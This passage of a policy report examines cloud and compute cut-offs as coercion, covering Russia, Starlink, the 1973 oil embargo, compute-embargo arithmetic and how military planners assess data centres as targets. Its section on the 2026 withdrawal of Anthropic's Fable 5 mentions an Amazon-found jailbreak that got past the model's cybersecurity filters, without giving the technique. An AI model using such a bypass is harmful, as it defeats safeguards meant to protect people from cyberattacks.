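Microsoft said that it had not looked at the unit's data and had relied on its own business records, the kind of evidence Ansari describes. The review also gave the unit time to move the archive, which, according to the Guardian, left the Dutch data centre within days of the August article. The Guardian's sources said it would go to Amazon's cloud. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity. There is no public sign that the unit gave up the surveillance after losing Microsoft as a supplier.

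Ukraine's troops relied on Starlink from the first weeks of the war and had no comparable alternative, so a decision by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the service, could affect a military operation within hours. In September 2022 Musk refused a request to activate Starlink near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage switched off in part of southern Ukraine that month, during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

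### Russia and the loss of Western clouds

Russia is the closest case to a broad wartime cut-off of cloud services, but it happened slowly. In March 2022, within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, and AWS and Google stopped accepting new cloud customers there. The companies mostly acted before the law required them to, and many existing customers kept their accounts.

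Legal bans on important kinds of business software came later. In December 2023 the EU banned the supply of software for managing companies and for industrial design to Russian businesses. Microsoft then told Russian corporate customers that it would suspend a long list of cloud products from 20 March 2024. In June 2024 the US Treasury announced a ban on cloud services for the same kinds of software, which took effect on 12 September. A Russian company that began replacing these services when the war started had about two years before it lost the last of them.

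Russia also depended less on foreign clouds than most of Europe. AWS had no data centres there. Since 2015 a Russian law had required companies to keep Russians' personal data on servers in the country, so banks, phone companies and government departments already ran many of their main systems there. Large Russian technology companies could take on more customers, and businesses moved to Yandex Cloud, VK, Rostelecom and Cloud.ru, which grew out of the state-controlled bank Sber.

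Hardware was a bigger problem than software, because Western manufacturers had also stopped selling servers to Russia. In March 2022 the newspaper Kommersant reported that officials feared the state would run short of data storage within about two months. Officials discussed taking over equipment that departing companies left behind. No general failure of government services followed. The government legalised parallel imports (goods brought in without the brand owner's consent), and traders supplied equipment through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and other countries. Many businesses kept using their old Western software without updates or used unlicensed copies.

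This adaptation was expensive, and much of the harm is hard to see from outside. Companies paid for migrations they had not planned, and software without updates is easier to break into. Russian AI developers could no longer legally buy or rent the newest chips. Their models trail American and Chinese ones, but they already did before the war. In adapting, companies also moved more of their systems to Russian data centres, some of which were physically attacked in 2026.

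The war in Ukraine continued, but restrictions on cloud services were a small part of a very large set of sanctions, so they cannot have had much separate influence on the Russian government. Russia's experience is good evidence that a large country with its own cloud companies can survive a cut-off spread over two years. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a country without such companies if it lost cloud access in a day.

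### Two AI models withdrawn in one evening

The US government imposed the fastest cut-off of the period on an American company's AI models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive work, and put Fable on general sale with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

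Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models through AWS, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

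The next day, a Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models. At 1 p.m. Washington time, they gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to a source at the company. Anthropic did not comply. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence for foreign users, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

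The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence. The second ground is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using it against every foreign person. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

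The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

The cloud platforms followed within hours. AWS (2026) had been offering Fable 5 from its Virginia and Stockholm regions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models for all users in all regions. A copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) gives its time as 9:26 p.m. in Washington, about four hours after the letter arrived. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's site for software developers, removed Fable 5 from all versions of its coding assistant the same day. Customers whose requests ran in Sweden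 also lost the model, although Sweden's government had no part in the decision.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. But the immediate damage was probably small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working, so most customers could switch that evening. Losing a model that a hospital had relied on for a year would do more damage.

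This was a security control on models, not an attempt to coerce a rival. Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, so the letter mainly extended the block to allies and to foreigners in the United States. Washington was demanding something from Anthropic, not from them. InfoQ (2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that the government would then lift the control.

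Anthropic did most of what the government wanted. It trained a new filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, though the filter also stops more harmless requests. It promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and to provide staff to help test them. The company still says the danger was slight. In its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for not taking the warning seriously.

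The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and a group of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, but kept the requirement for Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return on the cloud platforms later. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos for its foreign partners.

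Allied governments had reacted strongly by then. Britain asked for an exemption at the G7 summit in Evian, the week after the letter, and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). President Macron said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the decision a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

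Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that on 16 June French Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the civil service would adopt a tool built on models from the French company Mistral. He also said that France's domestic intelligence agency had chosen a French company to replace the American software firm Palantir. Palantir replied that its contract, which the agency had renewed for several years in late 2025, remained in force. Governments rarely choose suppliers in four days, so Lecornu probably used the cut-off as an occasion to announce decisions already under way. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Anthropic, reported a surge of interest from customers.

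### Suspend first, seek permission later

Adobe, Microsoft and Anthropic all chose to cut off more people than the authorities wanted to reach, or to act before anyone had clearly told them to, and then worked out with officials how to resume. This helps to explain why many of these cut-offs were short. Adobe had its licence in three weeks, Nayara had its email back in days, and Anthropic's customers waited less than three weeks for Fable.

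How quickly access came back depended partly on whether the provider had a reason to ask for permission. Adobe stood to lose all its subscribers in one country, Microsoft faced a court hearing in India, and Anthropic had lost its newest product. By contrast, Microsoft resisted even a request from ATB's trustees for the bank's records, and gave way only after a court order. The harm from a short suspension also depends on the customer. A designer can wait three weeks for Photoshop, but a bank that cannot make payments may fail within days.

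Most of the cut-offs were meant for a narrow target: one prosecutor, one bank, one refiner, part of one intelligence agency's service. When a cut-off spread to a whole country or the whole world, as with Adobe and Anthropic, it was because the company read an order cautiously or had difficulty telling users apart. Only Russia faced a broad cut-off that governments intended to last, and it took more than two years to complete. None of these cut-offs was fast, broad and lasting, and a government would need all three to disable a rival's computing in a crisis.

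None of the target governments is known to have changed its policy because of a cloud cut-off. But most of these cut-offs came with no demand that the customer could meet, which weakens this as evidence that coercion fails. Amsterdam Trade Bank, for example, could not have ended the war in Ukraine, nor could Venezuela's photographers have removed their president. Successful threats may also be missing from the record. If a government privately threatens to cut off a rival's cloud access and the rival gives way, the service stays on and the public may never hear of the threat.

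## How a compute embargo compares with an oil embargo

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 came with public demands, unlike most of the cut-offs since 2018. It hit some of the richest countries in the world, and historians have had fifty years to study what it achieved. The US State Department made the comparison in its Pax Silica Declaration on AI and supply chains, writing that this century runs on compute as the last one ran on oil and steel. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises* finds that the comparison holds only in part.

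### The embargo of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to win back land they had lost in 1967. On 17 October the Arab oil exporters began to use what became known as the oil weapon. According to *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988), they stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands, and most of them also cut their total exports so that the two countries could not buy the same oil from somebody else. They planned to cut by another 5% every month until they got what they wanted. They promised oil to other countries based on each country's stance on Israel, and classed Britain as friendly but, at first, not Japan.

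OPEC, the wider group of exporters that includes Iran and Venezuela, never declared an embargo. Its members raised the price of oil in a separate decision.

In November the Arab members of OPEC produced 4.4 million barrels a day less than in September, a drop equal to 7.5% of world output, according to the economist James Hamilton. Producers such as Iran replaced only a small part of the loss. The economist Lutz Kilian thinks this drop overstates the embargo's effect, because Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had produced unusually large amounts in September and would have cut back somewhat anyway.

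The ban on particular countries worked much less well than the general cut. The journalist Anthony Sampson reports that American imports of Arab oil fell by 98%, from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000 in February 1974. But that oil had been a small part of American consumption, so total supplies fell by only 7.4%. The international oil companies quietly shared out what they had, and the Dutch lost no more than their neighbours. Some Arab oil probably reached the United States despite the ban. In Time's *SUPPLY*, an oil trader described how a tanker could leave Libya for a permitted port, switch papers and arrive anywhere. Governments helped the Dutch less than the companies did. Britain refused to send them any oil, and the Netherlands' European partners agreed to help only after it threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

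The rise in price did the most damage. A barrel cost less than $3 before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Everyone paid more, including countries the Arab states had classed as friends. Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* calls the embargo largely symbolic, because rerouting spared its targets any major loss of supply and OPEC's output hardly changed. The claim about output is hard to reconcile with Hamilton's monthly figures, though a deep cut lasting a few months might not stand out in a longer series. The two accounts are compatible on rerouting, because a worldwide shortage raises everyone's price however companies distribute the oil.

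American policy made the shortage worse. Price controls gave domestic producers little reason to pump more, and more than a thousand filling stations had closed for lack of petrol by June 1973, four months before the war. Hamilton cites an estimate that time spent queuing added 50% to the cost of petrol for city drivers in March 1974. The embargo was one of several causes of the rise in US unemployment from 4.9% to 8.5% between 1973 and 1975.

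### What the Arab states won

The Arab governments wanted Israel to return the territory it had taken in 1967, grant the Palestinians their "legitimate rights" and accept a change in the status of Jerusalem. They hoped industrial countries would put pressure on Israel directly, or on Washington.

Licklider traced the Middle East policy of five target countries from 1967 to 1982, using published material and interviews with former officials. The Dutch signed a European statement in November 1973 calling on Israel to end its occupation, but their foreign minister had recommended almost the same position the year before. The Arab states kept the embargo on the Netherlands, and the Dutch offered nothing more. Canada abstained on a United Nations resolution it had previously opposed, and Britain did not change its policy.

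Japan looked like the perfect target, because it had no historical ties to Israel and got about 70% of its energy from imported oil. The Arab states apparently asked it to break diplomatic and economic relations with Israel, give them military help and put pressure on Washington. Japan met none of these demands in substance, though it threatened to reconsider its policy towards Israel and promised up to $3.3 billion in aid to the Middle East, much of which seems never to have arrived. The Arab states still reclassified Japan as friendly on 25 December.

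The most practical concession came from European governments that refused to let the United States use their bases to resupply Israel. Washington also opened talks with the oil producers, alongside its talks with Egypt, Syria and Israel (Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*). Egypt and Israel agreed to separate their forces in January 1974, and the embargo ended in March without the withdrawal the Arab states had demanded. Licklider thinks American policy would have been much the same without the embargo, because Secretary of State Henry Kissinger worried more about the Soviet Union than about oil. But the political economist Klaus Knorr listed the events of 1973 as one of only four examples of successful economic coercion.

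Licklider attributes the failure to the target countries' domestic politics. The oil weapon hurt a great many people, but it did not threaten the jobs of those who made policy on Israel. Business groups in all five countries pressed for a more pro-Arab policy and got little. No election was close, no prominent politician seems to have changed position, and no significant party attacked its government for failing to cope.

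All five governments became more sympathetic to the Palestinians over the following years. Licklider attributes this mainly to Arab wealth, since the price rise had turned the oil states into customers whom no exporter wanted to offend. This precedent applies poorly to compute because the Arab states earned more by selling less. A government that bars sales of chips or cloud services reduces its own companies' revenue, unless other buyers are already waiting for the same capacity.

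### Barrels, chips and rented hours

A country burns oil and needs more the next day, but the chips it owns keep working for years after an embargo begins. A chip embargo only stops it from replacing them or adding more. Rented compute is more like oil, because the customer needs a continuous supply. That supply is more fragile than oil's, because the provider can end it in minutes and the customer cannot store compute in reserve.

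| | Oil in 1973 | Chips a country owns | Compute it rents abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks, as tanks run down | Years, as machines age | Hours |
| Storage | Tanks | Spare chips, which lose value quickly | None for computing time |
| Substitutes | Few at first; thrift, coal and new oilfields later | Weaker chips, more efficient software | Another provider, or its own machines |
| Rerouting | Easy, since most barrels are interchangeable | Slow, through middlemen | Quick, if copies of the data exist and others have room |
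| Chokepoints | Producing states, straits | Chip design and manufacture | Control planes, data centres, cables, power |
| Who controls them | Producer governments | The chip suppliers' states | Provider, home state, host state |

Compute cannot be stored for later use, as oil can, but customers can keep what it produces. A developer that trained a model on rented machines still has the model after a cut-off, provided it kept a copy, and running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

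Rerouting oil was easy in 1973 partly because the Arab states had no say over what Iran or Venezuela sold. The United States has more reach over chips. Its November 2026 rule claims authority over some later uses of American chips, even when no American company is involved. But it still relies on middlemen who profit from evasion, as the Arab states did with tankers leaving Libya.

Analysts disagree about whether compute or oil is easier to control. CSIS argues that nobody can dominate compute as oil producers once dominated oil, because chips, software, energy and data centres are separate chokepoints. It concludes that pressure will be more limited and conditional. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that commodity trade is spread over many suppliers, whereas a handful of companies, and in some cases one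 person, can withdraw access to AI.

CSIS is right about the number of chokepoints but too reassured by it. A data centre needs chips, software and electricity together, so a party that can withhold any one of them can eventually stop it. A government that withholds one input also invites those who control other inputs to do the same. For example, the United States leads in advanced chips, and China refines about 90% of the rare earths, which are metals that chipmakers and data centres need.

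Oil can also be more concentrated than Just Security suggests. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) notes that about 20 million barrels a day, a fifth of world consumption, passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2023, and that pipelines can carry only part of that around the strait. When the war with Iran disrupted traffic there in 2026, the International Energy Agency called it the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

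For a country that rents most of its compute, natural gas may be a better comparison than oil. Russia supplied about 40% of the European Union's gas imports at its peak, much of it by pipeline, and a customer who relies on a pipeline cannot simply replace that gas with deliveries by tanker. When Russia sharply reduced the flow after invading Ukraine in 2022, European countries had to find new suppliers quickly and at great expense, but they did so and continued to support Ukraine.

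### Three years under an embargo

An invented example illustrates the difference between stock and flow. A state needs 100 units of compute. It rents 60 from a foreign cloud and gets the other 40 from machines it owns. Essential work, such as payments and hospital records, takes 30 units. A rival state also has 100 units, and its compute grows by half every year. Without an embargo, the first state would keep pace, mostly by renting more.

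Suppose the foreign provider's government orders a cloud cut-off but still lets the state buy chips. The state drops to 40 units on the first day, 10 more than its essential work needs. It then builds its own data centres, and the available sites and electricity allow it to add 20 units a year on top of replacing worn-out machines. After three years it is back to 100 units.

Suppose the government instead imposes a chip embargo that lets existing rentals continue but allows no new ones. The target state loses no compute on the first day. But it cannot replace its own machines, and each year a tenth of those still running break down or become too costly to run. Its total compute falls to 96 after one year, 92 after two and 89 after three.

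| Units of compute | First day | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| State under a cloud cut-off | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| State under a chip embargo | 100 | 96 | 92 | 89 |
| State under both | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 |

The cloud cut-off looks much worse at first, but by the third year the chip embargo leaves the targeted state further behind its rival, with 26% of the rival's compute rather than 30%. How much each measure hurts depends on what the compute is used for. A tax office processes roughly the same number of returns every year, so the cut-off would badly disrupt its work, while the chip embargo would have little effect. Both would hurt a company trying to build the best AI model in the world.

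If both measures are applied together, the essential work is unaffected for more than two years. It suffers only once the owned machines fall below 30 units, which is too late to be much help to a government that hopes to force a decision within a month.

The example assumes the essential work can run at home. If 20 of the 30 essential units were in the foreign cloud, they would stop on the first day. The state has enough machines at home to run them, but it would have to switch off 20 units of other work, and it would need the data and software in place. A week without hospital records could do more harm than the three years of shortage that follow.

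A chip embargo also has little effect if the state can still rent more compute. With 36 units of its own after a year, the state would have to rent 114 to match its rival's 150. It would then be renting three-quarters of its compute rather than 60%, so a later cloud cut-off would hurt it far more. A coercer might therefore see some advantage in letting the state rent more for a while.

### When a threat works

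A target gives in when it expects to lose more from the embargo before it finds substitutes than it is asked to give up. It must also consider the chance that the coercer will cut it off even if it complies.

Let *L* be the target's total loss from an embargo until it has substitutes, and *V* the value to the target of what it would have to concede. Let *p* be the chance of an embargo if it refuses, and *c* the chance of one if it complies. On average, the target loses *p* × *L* if it refuses and *V* + *c* × *L* if it complies, so it should give in if (*p* − *c*) × *L* is greater than *V*.

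In the cloud cut-off above, the state starts 60 units short and closes the gap steadily over three years, so it loses 90 unit-years of computing. If each unit-year is worth $10 million, *L* is $900 million. If the chance of a cut-off is 80% when the state refuses and 10% when it complies, the state should concede anything it values at less than $630 million. It might therefore give way in a trade dispute, but it wouldn't give up territory. If a second provider could take over all the rented work within three months, *L* would fall to $75 million, and the state should concede only what it values at less than about $50 million.

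The difference between *p* and *c* matters as much as the size of the loss. If a government expects to stay cut off whatever it does, the two are equal and no threat will change its behaviour. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, calls this the commitment problem and thinks it applies to the controls on selling China advanced chipmaking technology, which few people expect Washington to lift no matter what Beijing does. Such controls give China a reason to build substitutes rather than to bargain.

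A threat is credible if backing down would hurt the sender more than carrying it out. The sender has to weigh the lost sales, possible retaliation and customers looking elsewhere that would follow from carrying it out against losing the concession and being taken less seriously next time. A leader can make backing down more damaging by announcing the threat in public. But Licklider found that open pressure changes the issue for the target from the disputed policy to whether it will let a foreign government push it around. A public threat can therefore raise *V* along with *p*, which is a reason to make it privately.

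The sender's position usually weakens over time, because the target's losses shrink as it finds substitutes while the sender keeps losing sales. Iacoviello cites a model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the sender can bear its losses for longer than the target can hold out. Senders often can, since research quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Trade Sanctions* (2025) finds that the harm to targets is large and often long-lasting, while the harm to senders tends to be small and brief. A target that can retaliate, as China can, is harder to outlast.

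### How often sanctions succeed

*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Global Sanctions Database lists 1,547 sanctions cases between 1950 and 2023. Economists and political scientists used to disagree about whether sanctions worked. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect that sanctions would drive it out within a year, but many political scientists doubted it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, almost everyone in both fields expected sanctions to hurt the Russian economy but not to make the army withdraw.

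The best-known count, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, found that sanctions had worked in 40 of 115 cases between 1914 and 1990, or about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those successes (The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*), which would lower the success rate to about 4%. He argued that direct or indirect force had decided the outcome in 18 of the 40 cases, and that in eight the target had never conceded. A compute embargo could be just as hard to assess, because a cut-off during a military crisis would come alongside troop movements and other sanctions. If the target then backed down, researchers could disagree for decades about whether losing cloud access had contributed.

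The success rate of sanctions also depends on the type of sanction and what the sender demands. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) estimates a success rate of about 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20% for most targeted ones, such as those on a single sector. A compute embargo is a targeted sanction. Iacoviello reports that sanctions at least partly succeeded in about 40% of cases where the sender wanted better treatment of human rights, but failed much more often where it wanted to destabilise a government or change a specific policy.

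Harsher sanctions are not reliably more effective. Work published by Tufts University compares the long campaigns against Iraq and Iran and finds that both did crippling damage but produced no observable concessions.

Licklider borrows a three-step scheme from Håkan Wiberg, who belongs to the Norwegian-Swedish tradition of peace research. A sanction has to deny the target the product, the shortage has to damage the economy, and the damage has to change the government's policy. Even if a sender had a 70% chance of success at each step, it would complete all three only about a third of the time. A cloud cut-off achieves the first step within hours, faster than any oil embargo. Whether it does serious economic damage depends on what was running in the cloud and how well the customer had prepared. The oil weapon failed at the third step, and computing gives the sender no special advantage there.

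Acting quickly gives an embargo some advantage. CNAS advises states that impose sanctions to aim for major and immediate damage, and Iacoviello finds that gradual escalation gives targets time to adapt. In this respect, a sudden cloud cut-off has better prospects than a chip embargo or a slow withdrawal like that of Western software from Russia.

These counts can miss threats that succeeded, and so can the record of cloud cut-offs. Iacoviello notes that in earlier decades large countries often got their way by threatening sanctions, so mainly the countries that resisted were sanctioned and counted.

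### Chinese companies on American chips

China's use of rented American chips is the most important real case. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. Tan judges that this is enough chips to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Losing access would seriously harm INF Tech but make almost no difference to China as a whole.

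Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200 chips in Japan is worth $1.2 billion. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have relied mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Losing all such rentals on the same day would interrupt work at several of China's leading AI developers.

China as a whole is much less exposed than the state in the example. ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its compute through remote access, so a complete cut-off would reduce its compute from 100 units to about 80, rather than to 40. The publicly known rentals are mostly for developing AI, so Chinese payments and hospitals would probably carry on as before.

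The companies that would suffer most don't decide Chinese foreign policy. Tencent might give up a lot to keep its machines in Japan, but it has no say over Taiwan or the South China Sea. In 1973 business groups had little influence on policy towards Israel even in democracies, and there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese companies to have more in Beijing. A threat to cut off rented compute is more likely to work if Washington asks for something Beijing would lose little by conceding.

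In 2025 China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports in response to the American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies and, in part, to American tariffs. Each side then suspended its new measures for a year. Tan counts this as evidence of American leverage, because the United States kept its supply of rare earths partly by suspending its new controls. It is also evidence of Chinese leverage. China makes 93% of the world's magnets of the kind the American defence industry needs, and it got the United States to shelve a rule within weeks of issuing it. Each government won relief from the other's latest measure, but neither gave up a long-standing policy.

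Cutting off new magnets, like cutting off new chips, does not stop equipment already in use, so a fighter aircraft in service keeps flying. But factories that build with magnets need a steady supply, as users of oil do, and stop when their stocks run out. China can therefore do visible damage to American manufacturers within months, while much of the harm to China from a chip embargo builds up over years, which gives China an advantage in a short crisis.

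### Using the lever or holding it back

Supporters of restricting cloud access argue that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to a Chinese company, it makes little sense to let that company use it over the internet. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. The rented chips are the same type the Pentagon uses in its work on automated targeting. Supporters also worry that Chinese developers will use American machines to catch up with American companies and then take their customers.

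They also argue that closing off rentals would increase US bargaining power, because an offer to sell China slightly better chips than it can make at home is worth less while Chinese companies can rent the best ones abroad. Tan warns, though, that this leverage is already fading. Whereas no importer in 1973 was thinking of turning Arab oil away, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting chip imports itself. It has also been pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and it responded coolly when Washington offered to allow sales of Nvidia's H200.

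Opponents would rather hold in reserve a measure that, in Tan's account, Washington could use only once. This slightly overstates the legal limit, because a licensing rule can be tightened, relaxed and tightened again, but it fairly describes how the target would respond. Once Chinese companies had moved their work to domestic chips, a second cut-off would deprive them of much less. The November 2026 rule has already used some of this leverage, and its grace period for existing rentals gives Chinese companies warning and some time to prepare.

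The other objections concern harm to the United States itself. China could restrict rare-earth exports again, and US intelligence agencies would lose whatever they learn from Chinese customers on American clouds. Checking every customer's identity is also expensive, and it could lead data-centre operators in Southeast Asia to choose Chinese chips that come with fewer checks. Tan cites a forecast that the region's market for shared data-centre space will grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years.

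For now, those customers have few other suppliers, because China is short of AI chips to export. Oil consumers were in a similar position in 1973. Three weeks into the embargo, President Nixon announced a plan to make the United States self-sufficient in energy by 1980 (Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*), but the country missed that target by decades. Consumers gradually used less oil, though, and producers outside OPEC pumped more. OPEC lost market share and had spare capacity until the 2000s, according to the Reuters columnist John Kemp. Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 to support the price, but the price collapsed in 1986.

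## How military planners assess a data centre as a target

A strike destroys the machines, whereas an embargo leaves them intact and most of them still in use. Air forces have bombed factories, refineries and power stations since the First World War, often with disappointing results, and the methods they developed for choosing such targets also apply to data centres.

### Why armed forces use commercial clouds

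Drones, satellites and radars collect far more data than military staff can read, so armed forces use AI to sort and combine it, which takes a great deal of compute. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes commercial providers as the only organisations now able to handle data on this scale and predicts that armed forces will depend on them more.

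The United States is the most open about buying commercial cloud services for its military. In 2022 the Pentagon chose AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract* describes four contracts that run until 2028 under a shared $9 billion ceiling. The companies compete for individual orders, which total more than $3.9 billion according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. One order, listed in OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026), went to AWS as the only bidder and covers two and a half years of cloud services for the agency that develops missile defences.

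The Department of the Navy (2026) announced its own JWCC orders in June and listed resilience among the benefits, since private connections reduce dependence on any single point. According to MeriTalk's *DISA Opens Bidding on $21.6B UCM Core Cloud Contract*, a much larger successor contract could run for ten years. Only American hyperscalers could bid, and the deadline was 6 October 2026.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules also restrict where these companies may keep its data. DFARS's *Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas* requires cloud providers to keep government data inside the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official authorises another location. A provider may therefore keep the data on an American base in Germany, but needs authorisation to keep it in a commercial data centre outside the base. The rule makes a given foreign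 cloud region less likely to hold American military data, but it does not bind other countries' armed forces.

Some military systems may need computing nearby. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and return. This delay, called latency, would not affect an officer drafting a supply plan, but it might affect a system that tracks incoming missiles, which would also be useless if the connection failed. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* therefore expects armed forces to put computing close to where they use it, or on the weapon system itself. It says any military use of the Gulf data centres was more likely to involve running AI than storing data, though it found no public evidence of either. The Pentagon's draft requirements for the successor to JWCC, its cloud computing contract, include computers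 that soldiers can carry or mount in vehicles, and portable data centres that can run on a poor connection.

### What planners ask

American planners use a method called target system analysis, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). A target system is a group of parts that together perform a function, such as an air defence network or an oil industry. The planner starts from the commander's objective, identifies the enemy systems that obstruct it, and then studies how each system's parts depend on one another. A single building matters only for its role in the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* likewise states that no target is important merely because it exists.

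Once planners know what the system does and which parts it relies on, they estimate how long it would take for the enemy to feel the loss of one part. The manual calls this interval "depth". If a shortage would take six months to arrive, the enemy can use that time to find a substitute.

They also ask how much damage the system can absorb and still do its job, which the manual calls cushion. Idle capacity counts towards it, and so does capacity that serves civilians, because a government can take that over. A defence ministry that loses a tenth of its compute may still have enough if it can remove online shops and video services from the remaining machines. Stored reserves also help. For an army, these are spare copies of its data and trained models.

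The manual defines mobility, another of these measures, as the time needed to shift a target's function from one place to another. Although a data centre is fixed in place, its work can move, sometimes within minutes, if the customer has a current copy elsewhere and another site has room. Two tenants of the same building can therefore be very different targets.

Recuperation is the time and cost of restoring a target's function. After a strike on a data centre, a customer may restart its service on other machines in a day, while the owner needs a year or more to rebuild. A planner who estimates only the rebuilding time will overestimate the strike's effect.

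Finally, the planner has to say what effect the strike should have and whether something other than a bomb could achieve it. The Air Force manual gives the example of a commander who wants to stop an enemy receiving satellite images before a war has begun. Diplomats could persuade the country that sells the images to stop selling them, or the government could buy up the supply. Similarly, if a cloud provider's home state is friendly to the attacker, sanctions might cut off the enemy's cloud access and stop its work without damaging the data centre.

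Politics can also remove a target from consideration. American commanders need approval from the president or the defence secretary for certain sensitive targets, including some whose destruction could cause serious diplomatic trouble. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say commanders may also restrict attacks on things their own side uses, such as mobile phone towers. Commercial clouds raise both problems, because the enemy's data may be on the same machines as data from an ally's banks, in a neutral country. UNIDIR warns that attacks on military cloud services could spread a conflict to neutral states in this way.

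### Chinese writing on information nodes

Chinese military writers put the flow of information at the centre of their theory. Jeffrey Engstrom's RAND Corporation report *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018) surveys their work. They describe modern war as a contest between whole systems of forces, sensors, commanders and networks, in which one side wins when the other's parts can no longer work together, even if many of them survive.

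Engstrom found four kinds of target in this literature: the flow of information, including data links and important network sites; essential functions such as command and reconnaissance; the structure that connects the parts; and the timing of operations. Attackers can disrupt that timing by slowing the enemy's cycle of finding, deciding and striking.

A commercial data centre that carried an army's sensor data would fit the first category. This is an inference from a general theory, not evidence that Beijing plans to attack any particular cloud. The theory is also less unusual than its vocabulary makes it sound. The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly write that nearly every target system has some central control function, and that neutralising it may be crucial.

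### Four kinds of site

The planner's questions have different answers for different facilities.

| Facility | What it does | When the loss is felt | What can replace it | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
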